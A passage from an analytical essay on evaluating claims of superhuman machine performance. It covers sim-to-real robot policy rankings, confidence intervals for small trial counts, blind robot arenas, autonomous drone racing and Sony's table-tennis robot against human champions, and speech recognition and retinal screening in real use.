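Each simulator ranks one pair of policies in the wrong order. Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which differ by 5 points in reality, so its MMRV is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or 3.3 points. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is 20 points. A developer who trusted Simulator 2 would choose a policy whose real success rate is 30 points lower than the best one's.

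The correlation depends heavily on which policies are compared. Without policy A, simulator 1's correlation falls from 0.96 to −1, because the only two policies left are the ones it ranks in the wrong order. With policy A included, its correlation is 0.96 even though it underestimates every policy's performance by 10 to 20 points.

### How well SIMPLER did

Li and colleagues compared six policies on three kinds of task with one of Google's robots. Scores in SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 with the real results and an average MMRV of 0.056. They also ranked the policies by how well they predicted the expert's movements in held-back recordings, a test that is easy to run but that the theory of imitation learning gives us reason to distrust. That ranking had a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

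The choice of policies probably made real-robot success easier for SIMPLER to predict. Three of the six were versions of a single policy, RT-1, saved at different stages of training. One was saved near the start, and even a mediocre simulator can show that a barely trained policy performs badly.

I find the tests with altered scenes more convincing, since they compare a policy with itself.

On the real robot, a new plain-coloured table lowered the success rate by 4 points on average and a patterned one by 25. In the simulator, the drops were 2 and 24 points. Octo-Base had also been far more sensitive to the simulated arm's appearance than another policy, RT-1-X. To check whether this held on the real robot, the researchers wrapped its arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

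Getting this far required carefully matching the simulator to the real robot. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a can when it replayed movements that had picked up the can in reality, so the researchers tuned its stiffness and damping until it followed the real motion. Matching only some of the visuals could make the scores less predictive. On the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 with a photographed background and realistic textures on the drawer, and fell to 0.050 when the arm had realistic textures too. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should check a simulator against paired real tests instead of trusting it because it looks realistic.

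Even the best version left a gap of 13.6 points between simulated and real success on the drawer tasks. That hardly matters for choosing between policies, but it matters a lot for comparing a policy with people. If a person succeeds in 90% of real attempts and a policy in 95% of simulated ones, a gap of that size could easily mean that the policy does worse than the person on a real robot.

Newer studies also find that rankings carry over better than rates. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, ran three policies 30 times in each of four matched settings, both in simulation and on a real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm in all four settings, but the simulated and real rates of safety violations had a correlation of only 0.09. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the real arm, so the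 simulator showed what kind of accident to expect, but not how often. Rates from 30 runs are noisy, which may have hidden a weak relationship.

Correlations based on only a few policies are also unstable. *H2RBench* (2026) tested four methods on each task and pooled 16 method–task pairs to reduce this problem. But if one task is hard in both simulation and reality and another is easy in both, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulation scores don't distinguish better methods from worse ones. *H2RBench* therefore also reports the MMRV, which measures errors in the ranking of methods within each task.

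### What twenty attempts can show

Real trials avoid the simulator's errors, but they are slow, so researchers often run only a few. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. The simple margin of error used for ImageNet would put its true success rate between 77% and 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With observed rate p, n attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

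(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is about 70% to 97%, so it could fail anywhere from 3% to 30% of the time.

Suppose one policy succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts (90%) and another in 15 of 20 (75%). This is weak evidence that the first is better, because if the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 90% and 75%, researchers need about 100 attempts with each policy. To detect a difference between 90% and 85% with the same probability, they need nearly 700 with each.

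Some recent gains on real robots are too large to be due to chance. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, the margin of error on that 21.6-point difference is about 6 points. The result for a single task, with only 30 attempts, could still be off by 15 points or more.

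### Blind comparisons on real arms

Running more attempts doesn't remove bias if the person running them favours one policy. That person places the objects, decides when an attempt has failed and judges borderline cases, and researchers usually know which policy is theirs. Conditions can also change during testing. If one policy runs in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may face different light and more worn gripper pads. Blind trials hide which policy is running, and randomising the order keeps changing conditions from consistently favouring one policy. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute used blind trials, alongside tests in simulation, to evaluate policies trained on many tasks at once (*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025).

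*RoboArena* (2025) spreads blind testing across many laboratories. Evaluators choose their own task and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The project compared seven policies this way, with a total of 612 comparisons at seven academic institutions, according to *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later evaluation project.

The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses for language models. It gives each policy a strength and assumes that

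P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded results. If A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1, A should beat B 75% of the time, B should beat C 67% of the time, and A should beat C 86% of the time. Comparisons between A and B therefore also say something about A and C. This is useful because seven policies make 21 pairs, and 612 comparisons come to only about 29 per pair.

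A standard robot benchmark fixes the tasks and reports success rates, usually from one site. RoboArena lets evaluators choose the tasks, which adds variety but reduces control. This seems to improve the ranking of policies, since its results agreed better with an exhaustive ranking of the same policies than conventional single-site results did. But *RoboColosseum* points out that all the tests used one type of robot arm, and that free choice of tasks makes it hard to isolate the effect of a single change, which the altered LIBERO scenes do well. The ranking also depends on which tasks evaluators prefer, so a policy that is good with drawers and bad with cloth will rank higher if most of them choose drawers.

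A policy can rank high and still fail often, because its rank depends only on how it compares with other policies. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot policies, put the odds of the leading system beating π0 at 104 to 1 in favor in November 2026. General-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every model designed for robots. Yet on the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the best policy for each task reached an 80% success rate on only 43% of the tasks. That share was 25% three months earlier, so it may not stay low for long.

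### A car factory and a simulated humanoid

In two results from November 2026, a humanoid robot sorted car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success, and the best general-purpose language model succeeded in 61% of its attempts to control a simulated humanoid. These success rates may not be directly comparable, since the tasks differ and only the first used a real robot.

The factory robot ran Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Another model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

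This is good evidence that a learned policy can do useful work outside a laboratory. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) cites Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of additional training. Because the robot was prepared for this job, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would do an unfamiliar one. The same model's success rate varied widely in other tests. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking a mug off a hook and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks.

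Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts at Mercedes-Benz. If there were 50, with 48 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 87% to 99%. If there were 1,000, with the same success rate, it would run from about 95% to 97%.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a simulated test in which language models controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, by writing and running code. The models had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs they wrote. They then made ten scored attempts at each task in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

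GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but few individual tasks had a success rate near 61%. It succeeded every time on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model walked to its goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

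The result is evidence of breadth, since a model that wasn't built for this robot learned several unrelated jobs from five attempts each. Its implications for a real G1 are uncertain without paired tests like SIMPLER's. The laundry failures may be partly due to how the simulator handles cloth, because GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a T-shirt on XDOF's real robot, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. This is only a possibility, since that robot has different arms and was doing a different task.

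Neither percentage is a comparison with a person. Google DeepMind reported that the new model worked 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor in laboratory tests, but did not disclose how long the job took at Mercedes-Benz or how fast the line moved. At one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. Whether a worker would do better depends on how many brackets the worker sorts in an hour, how many go in the wrong place, and how often someone else has to fix a mistake.

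## Contests between robots and human champions

The strongest evidence for superhuman motor control comes from drone racing and table tennis, where robots have competed directly against human champions. These contests take place in the physical world, so the results don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. The rules determine who wins, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. The human competitors are also far more skilled than the people whose scores set most human baselines.

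### How Swift flies a race

Drone racers steer small four-rotor aircraft by remote control through a course of gates, at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. They wear goggles that show video from a camera on the drone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that flies by itself. Swift raced three champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven square gates. The pilots' drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift, and the pilots had a week to practise on the course.

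Swift first estimates its position in two ways. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera's images, and software compares them with a map of the course to calculate where the camera was. The software also tracks the drone's movement using the images and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. This second estimate is available even when no gate is in view, but its errors accumulate.

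A method called a Kalman filter combines the two estimates and gives more weight to the more precise one. In one dimension, if two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ have standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best combination is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the movement estimate puts the drone 10.0 metres along the course, with a standard error of 0.4 metres, and the estimate from the gate corners puts it at 10.5 metres, with a standard error of 0.2 metres. The combined estimate is 10.4 metres, with a standard error of 0.18 metres.

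The policy, a small network with two layers of 128 units, turns this information into commands 100 times a second. The commands set the drone's total thrust and how fast it rotates, which the pilots also control.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift's policy in a simulator, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, since seeing the gate makes the position estimate more accurate. They then flew the real drone around the course while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. They used these recordings to measure the errors in Swift's estimates and in the simulator's physics, added those errors to the simulator, and trained the policy further. In the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

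### Fifteen wins in 25 races

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Pilot's best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and its best race time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. The number of wins is weak evidence that Swift was the better racer, because it would have won at least 15 races about 21% of the time even if the two sides had been equally good. The lap times are better evidence because there were hundreds of them. Swift's median lap took 5.52 seconds, compared with 5.76 for the fastest human pilot. Some of this difference may be tactical, since the human pilots decided lap by lap whether to fly as fast as they could.

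Eight of Swift's ten defeats came from crashes, four into the opponent's drone and four into a gate. In the other two, it was slower. A human pilot who crashed could carry on if the drone still flew, but Swift had not been trained to recover. It also couldn't tell where its opponent was. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash, while Swift flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind.

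Kaufmann and colleagues add that Swift depends on the course looking as it did in training. A change in lighting could make it fail, whereas human pilots cope well with such changes.

### Where Swift's speed came from

Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots sat on the ground and couldn't feel the drone accelerate. The pilots had the faster camera, which took 120 images a second to Swift's 30. At that speed, a drone moves 17 centimetres between the pilots' images and 67 between Swift's.

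Quick reactions explain part of Swift's lead. On average, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots, about a quarter of the difference between the best race times. It also gained time in tight turns. In the split-S, where a drone flies through one gate and then dives back through another directly below it, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift gained some of its lead because human pilots plan no more than about one gate ahead, while Swift's training optimised its path over a longer stretch. If they are right, that part of the lead came from choosing a better path and not from better sensors. Racing a version of Swift with an extra 180-millisecond delay would help separate the two explanations.

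### The same champion in two arenas

Moving a drone to another arena can show how much its speed depends on prepared surroundings. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) compared a drone built at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi with the world champion Minchan Kim in two places. The first was the motion-capture arena where they had developed the drone. The second was a hangar without motion-capture cameras, where sunlight through the windows changed the lighting during the day.

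In the first arena, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap with its own sensors and Kim averaged 4.71. In the hangar, the drone averaged 6.02 seconds and Kim averaged 5.80.

The drone barely led Kim in the familiar arena. Its average of 4.65 seconds comes from only six laps, and Kim's average would be the same without one 15.75-second lap among his 196. In the unfamiliar hangar, Kim's lead was too large to be due to chance, and his best lap was 0.87 seconds faster than the drone's. But the hangar also had a different course, so the surroundings weren't the only change.

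The drone's lap times in the hangar were far more consistent than Kim's, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds compared with 0.40. But it crashed four times in 45 laps. Three of those crashes followed collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them. This drone followed a path calculated in advance, whereas Swift used a learned policy, so trouble with collisions isn't specific to Swift's design.

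Bosello and colleagues also tested their system at two other venues, one with outdoor lighting. They trained its vision on 80 additional images, adjusted the camera and calculated new flight paths. The drone beat a professional pilot known as Ion FPV in both time trials and direct races, which shows that a system can keep professional-level speed in a new place after modest adjustments by its developers. Ion FPV had been about 40% slower than Kim in the first arena, so the drone might not have beaten Kim.

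### MonoRace and its single camera

Swift's developers had used motion capture to tune it. A drone called MonoRace won without motion-capture tuning, in a competition run by an independent organiser. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, published in *Science Robotics* in October 2026, explain how their team from Delft University of Technology beat three world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. The race took place on 11 and 12 April 2025, not in November 2025 as DeGeurin (2026) states in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*.

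The top speed in the first autonomous drone racing competition, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, and MonoRace later reached 28.2 metres per second.

The organisers supplied the drones and banned all external tracking, even for tuning. MonoRace's single camera takes 90 images a second. The software crops each image to the area where it predicts the nearest gates will be, and a neural network marks the gates' pixels. Another program finds the gates' corners and calculates the drone's position from them. That calculation requires a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace had no preloaded map.

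A Kalman filter then combines the result with data from a motion sensor, as in Swift. The policy is even smaller than Swift's, with three layers of 64 units, and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. During training, the developers randomly varied the simulated drone's properties, mostly by 40% or more, so that the policy would work despite differences between the simulator and the real drone.

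MonoRace also had sensor problems. In hard turns, the acceleration exceeded what the motion sensor could measure, and the false readings caused several crashes. Bahnam and colleagues solved this by having the software switch to a prediction from a model of the drone. Interference from a camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights, but MonoRace still completed the full course with half of its images corrupted.

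The camera's flexible mount was another problem, because the camera's angle changed after crashes and repairs. The team then flew the course with one of its safer policies and compared where the software predicted each gate would appear in the images with where it actually appeared. A program adjusted the assumed camera angle to maximize the overlap between the predicted and actual gates. MonoRace could therefore handle a moved camera, but only after a test flight and recalibration.

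### Speed and reliability

MonoRace's best time for two laps of the 11-gate course was 16.56 seconds. The winner of a race between two human pilots on the same course took 19.14 seconds. This is strong evidence that MonoRace could fly the course faster than either pilot did, at least when it finished.

The wins are harder to interpret. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three champions in their races against MonoRace, and none for MonoRace in the final. The pilots may have failed to finish because they took more risks to keep up with a faster opponent, but the published times are not enough to establish this.

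Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies and named each after its fastest time in seconds. M17 flew in the first round, and M16 in the semi-final and final.

| Policy | Fastest time | Successful flights | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M23 | 23 s | 38 of 43 | 76% to 95% |
| M17 | 17 s | 5 of 7 | 36% to 92% |
| M16 | 16 s | Not reported | |

M23 was fairly reliable, with a success rate of 88.4%, but it would have lost to a pilot who took 19 seconds. M17 was faster than the pilots, but seven flights are too few to show how reliable it was. If it finished five out of seven flights in the long run, it would finish three races in a row only 36% of the time.

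These figures may make the policies look less reliable than they were. Most of M23's failures came from hardware or development problems, and both of M17's crashes came from the false acceleration readings. After the researchers corrected for those readings, M17 completed all three of its flights. In simulation, every policy finished about 90% of the time, but the simulator didn't accurately model the position errors that caused some of the real crashes.

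MonoRace also depends heavily on the format of the race. Its software finds corners and calculates positions on the assumption that the gates are rectangular. As Bahnam and colleagues point out, people easily adapt to gates of other shapes without training. MonoRace can't detect other drones either. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it was fast enough to lap the others but flew into one of them and came third.

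### A human wins the next championship

In January 2026, Minchan Kim raced TII's drone again in the final of the next Abu Dhabi championship and won by five races to four. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim often let the drone take an early lead and then flew cleanly until it made a mistake. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

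TII's team, which Kim beat, had also recorded the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026) gives 12.832 seconds for the team behind MonoRace. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at TII, told Khaleej Times that the difference was Kim's ability to recover after a crash. She also said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that air disturbed by another drone can affect its sensors.

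A 5–4 score is far too close to show that Kim was better than the drone. But by the time the MonoRace study appeared in October 2026, with headlines about a drone that beat the best humans, a human had already won the following championship.

### Courses the drone has never seen

The drones in these races flew courses that their developers had prepared them for. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, show how narrow a policy trained on one course can be. They took a policy trained on a figure-of-eight course and added a gate on the path it already flew. The drone could have kept to the same path, but it became unstable after clearing the extra gate and crashed. Another policy, trained on a course that began with a right turn, also turned right at the start of a new course that began differently, and crashed.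 Both policies had in effect memorised one path instead of learning how to fly through gates.

Green and colleagues then trained a single policy on many courses at once. A program made each course by drawing a smooth closed curve through random points in the air and placing gates along it, so a drone could probably fly the course. When the policy's results on a course stopped changing, the program tended to replace that course with a new one.

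In simulation, this generalist policy succeeded in 69.8% of attempts on courses it had never seen. The best earlier method succeeded in 2.4%, and policies trained on a single course never succeeded. A version that used camera images and some information about the drone's motion succeeded in 60.8%. The researchers also flew the first version on a real drone, and it completed all four new courses designed by people without a failure.

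This largely answers the objection that a learned policy can fly only the course it trained on. After further training on a single course, the generalist, which had first trained on many, also flew that course at least as fast as a policy trained only on it, and needed about a quarter as much training to do so.

Without that extra training, the generalist was slower than policies trained on a single course, whose lap times in simulation were 14.5% shorter on average. The generalist took 9% longer on one course and 37% longer on another. Swift's median lap was only 4% shorter than the fastest pilot's, so adding even 9% to its lap time would have put it behind him. The pilots had practised for a week, though, and would probably have been slower on a course they had never flown. A fair test of general flying skill would time both sides' first attempts at a new course. According to Green and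 colleagues, even non-expert pilots can usually complete an unfamiliar course the first time without crashing, but the researchers didn't race their policy against anyone.

The generalist also had help with perception. The version on the real drone received the positions of the next two gates as numbers, and Green and colleagues call reducing the need for motion capture an important next step. The version that used images received images in which the next gate was at full brightness and later gates were dimmer, so it didn't need to work out their order. The researchers haven't yet measured how well either version handles moving gates or new obstacles.

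### Ace and its cameras around the court

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make the robot miss. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), earlier table tennis robots mostly played beginners or amateurs, often with equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin. Sony AI's robot Ace, an arm with eight joints on a moving base, plays under Japanese professional league rules.

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, locates the ball with nine cameras around the court, according to Particle.news' *Sony AI’s Ace Robot Defeats Elite Table Tennis Players in Regulated Matches*. Three other units track the ball closely enough to measure its spin. About 30 times a second, a policy plans the arm's next short movement from the ball's recent positions and spins, the arm's position and movement, and the kind of shot to play. Another program checks the plan for collisions. Ace learned to rally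 by trial and error in a simulator. It chooses its serves from a collection that its developers found by a separate search.

Ace's total latency is about 20 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the roughly 232 milliseconds of elite players. A ball that averages 10 metres per second travels the length of the table in 270 milliseconds, which would leave Ace about 250 milliseconds to move. A player at the end of the table who waited to see where the ball was going would have only 40 milliseconds, so players have to predict the shot from the opponent's movements or stand further back.

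In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who trained for an average of 20 hours a week, and two professionals. It won three of the five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals, though it won one game. In December 2025, it won one of two matches against professionals, as Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports.

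### Ace against ranked professionals

Ace's best results are from February to April 2026, when it played eight professionals with current or past world rankings. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the score of every game:

| Player | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | Women's 5 | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Miyuu Kihara | Women's 13 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
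| Shiomi | Women's 32 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Nagao | Women's 195 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Okano | Men's 179 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Ono | Men's 296 | 0 of 3 | No |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. It won ten of the 14 internal assessments, which had no outside umpires, and seven of the ten matches that had them, so the lack of outside umpires probably didn't inflate its record.

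Sony AI concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professional players. The results support this for women, against whom Ace won 13 of 14 matches, but not for men, against whom it won 4 of 10. Even the result for women comes from only four players, and repeated matches against the same player are not independent evidence. Rankings also predicted the men's results poorly. Ono, the lowest-ranked of all eight players, was the only one Ace never beat, so playing style may matter a lot.

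Whether Ace is superhuman therefore depends on the comparison group. It is certainly better than nearly everyone who plays table tennis. Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost both her matches, estimated that it could rank in the top ten among women but only about 50th among men. She thought men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. According to Sony AI, Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but can't match their highest spins.

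Ace probably had an advantage because all eight players were new to it, whereas its developers had trained it on shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals. Hirano said she normally looks for signs of how an opponent feels and how they expect to be attacked, but Ace gave her none. A player who faced Ace every month might find weaknesses that don't show in two or three matches.

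Shiomi is the only player who faced Ace in two separate sessions. She won one of four matches in February and neither of two in March. Her results did not improve, but six matches are too few to tell whether she had learned how to beat Ace, and the developers may have improved the robot between sessions.

### How much the sensors explain

Ace's sensors helped it, but they weren't enough on their own to beat professionals. Ace lost both of its professional matches in April 2025 with much of the same sensing equipment it used in 2026. Its ball detection time fell only from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. The developers made larger changes elsewhere, enlarging the networks, training them on shots from stronger players and rewarding the policy for moving into position early. They also made the arm lighter and gave it more powerful motors. These changes probably produced most of the improvement,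 although the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the opponents were different in 2026.

To test the effect of the sensors more directly, Sony's researchers also replayed shots that people had hit in the April 2025 matches and simulated how Ace would respond with less information. The share of shots it returned fell steadily as the sensors took fewer measurements per second. Without any measurement of spin, the share fell significantly but remained above 65%.

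### Whether better sensors should count

One could object that a robot's sensors are no reason to discount its victory. An eagle sees distant objects better than a person does, and nobody discounts that ability because its eyes are better. A company that wants a drone to inspect a bridge will care how quickly and safely it does the job, not whether a human pilot had the same information.

The objection is sound as long as the claim concerns a whole system doing a particular task. For example, there is no reason to slow Swift's reactions to match a human pilot's, because most of the pilot's delay comes from the human body, and reacting quickly is part of moving well. Sony AI (2026) likewise has good grounds to say that Ace can "perceive, decide, and act faster than humans", provided this refers to table tennis.

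The motion sensor is different because people also have a sense of motion, which normally helps them balance and steer. But a drone pilot sitting on the ground cannot feel the drone move. The race is still fair as a race, since all drone pilots fly this way, but without that sense it is weaker evidence about how well people and machines control movement in general. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving pilots a seat that moves with the drone.

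Ace's cameras are also fixed around the court, so its advantage in seeing the ball exists only where somebody has installed and calibrated them. Swift and MonoRace carry their sensors and could in principle use them anywhere. Other table tennis robots have the same limitation as Ace. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the humanoids playing table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table.

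Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes Ace as having "superhuman perception". Ace measures the position and spin of a ball faster than any person could. But perception in the usual sense includes recognising what is present and where, and table tennis requires very little of that. The ball is always the same size, the table doesn't move, and nothing else on the court has to be identified. The matches therefore don't show whether Ace could find a cup on a cluttered shelf.

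Similar limits apply to movement. Global Times also reports that a robot at the same games ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Few people would infer that it moves better than Bolt in general, because running in a straight line is only one kind of movement. Drone racing and table tennis involve quick decisions as well as speed, so a win is more impressive, but it still does not show that the robot moves better than humans in general.

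These contests establish that machines can achieve superhuman results at a particular physical task with particular equipment. MonoRace flew its course faster than champion pilots did, and Ace beat most of the professionals it played. But people kept some advantages in both sports. Kim could recover from collisions that ended the drone's race, and the professionals could put more spin on the ball than Ace could.

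## Records from cars, clinics and speech recognition in use

Drone races and table tennis matches take place where somebody has mapped the course or installed cameras. Systems in everyday use get less preparation. A speech recogniser receives whatever its users say, including mumbling and whispers, and a driverless car encounters all the traffic on its streets, including the occasional cyclist on the wrong side of the road. Average performance in everyday use therefore weights rare cases by how often they occur.

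Records of use also show the consequences of errors. A photograph test scores overlooking a child the same as confusing two breeds of terrier, but on the road, overlooking a child may injure someone, and the injury appears in the crash records. Unlike test scores, though, these results may not be due to the system alone, because the operator decides where it works and people often help it.

### Speech recognition after human parity

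The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate. With S wrong words, D missing words, I inserted words and N words actually spoken, it is

(S + D + I) / N

If someone says "turn left at the old church" and the system writes "turn left at old search", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

In 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system matched professional transcribers, who got about 5.9% of the words wrong on a standard set of recorded phone calls. IBM researchers soon repeated the human test with their own transcribers and measured an error rate of 5.1%. The claim of parity therefore depended on which transcribers set the baseline, just as the first superhuman score on ImageNet depended on a baseline set by one person.

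Accuracy also depended on who was speaking. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems, including Microsoft's, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers. The gap was about as large when speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that it came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar.

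Current systems do much better on clear speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation systems and measured error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech. That is well below the transcribers' 5.9%, but dictation is easier than transcribing a phone call between two people who interrupt each other. When people whispered, four of the systems left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%.

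In one test of the recognition model Qwen, a separate program that decides when somebody is speaking discarded whispers before they reached the model. Making that program less strict cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. A benchmark that feeds complete recordings straight to the model would miss this fault, but with the original setting, a person whispering into a phone in a library would lose about a third of the message.

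Accents still affect accuracy too. *PAREDA* (2026) consists of recorded discussions between researchers with different accents. OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 18.2% on the Australian recordings and 9.6% on the Indian ones. Background noise raised these rates to 22.5% and 14.7%, and playing the recordings at 1.5 times normal speed raised them to 26.0% and 14.8%. *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Whisper was also less accurate for Australian and British speakers than for Americans and Canadians. People would also find noisy and hurried speech harder, so the increases alone don't show that Whisper is worse than a human listener.

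To show that a speech recognizer is more accurate than people, researchers have to test both on the same recordings. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) did this with British listeners, using some recordings with added noise and others made through face masks. The large version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise. This is good evidence of superhuman accuracy under most of those conditions. But pub noise was the most natural of the noises tested, and telling one voice from many others is a large part of everyday listening.

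The choice of listeners can matter even more than the choice of noise. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker whose speech is severely impaired. Eight listeners who didn't know the speaker had an average error rate of 118%, measured in letters instead of words. A system that wrote nothing would have beaten them with an error rate of 100%, because every letter would be missing.

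Four of the speaker's assistants had an average error rate of 71%, and the best of them had 42%, significantly better than the recogniser. That assistant was used to understanding the speaker from sound alone and knew what the speaker was likely to say. Strangers are the relevant baseline for a device meant to help the speaker talk to them, but the assistant is a better baseline for a claim about superhuman hearing.

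### An eye test in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. It performed about as well as specialists in tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its later use at clinics in Thailand.

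Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images it rejected could be sent to a specialist elsewhere, which might mean a day off work.

Rejecting an unclear image is safer than guessing, so this doesn't show that the system misread eyes. It shows that accuracy on accepted images is only part of what a clinic needs to know. If a system rejects a share r of images and is right on a share a of the rest, the share of all images that get a correct answer is

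(1 − r) × a

Suppose a system that rejects 21% of images is right on 95% of the rest. It would give 75% of patients a correct answer on the day. A specialist who was right on 85% of images but could grade nearly all of them would give more patients a correct answer. The developers could raise the system's percentage with equipment such as better cameras or blackout curtains, without changing how well it recognises disease.

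### AI and radiologists in Swedish breast screening

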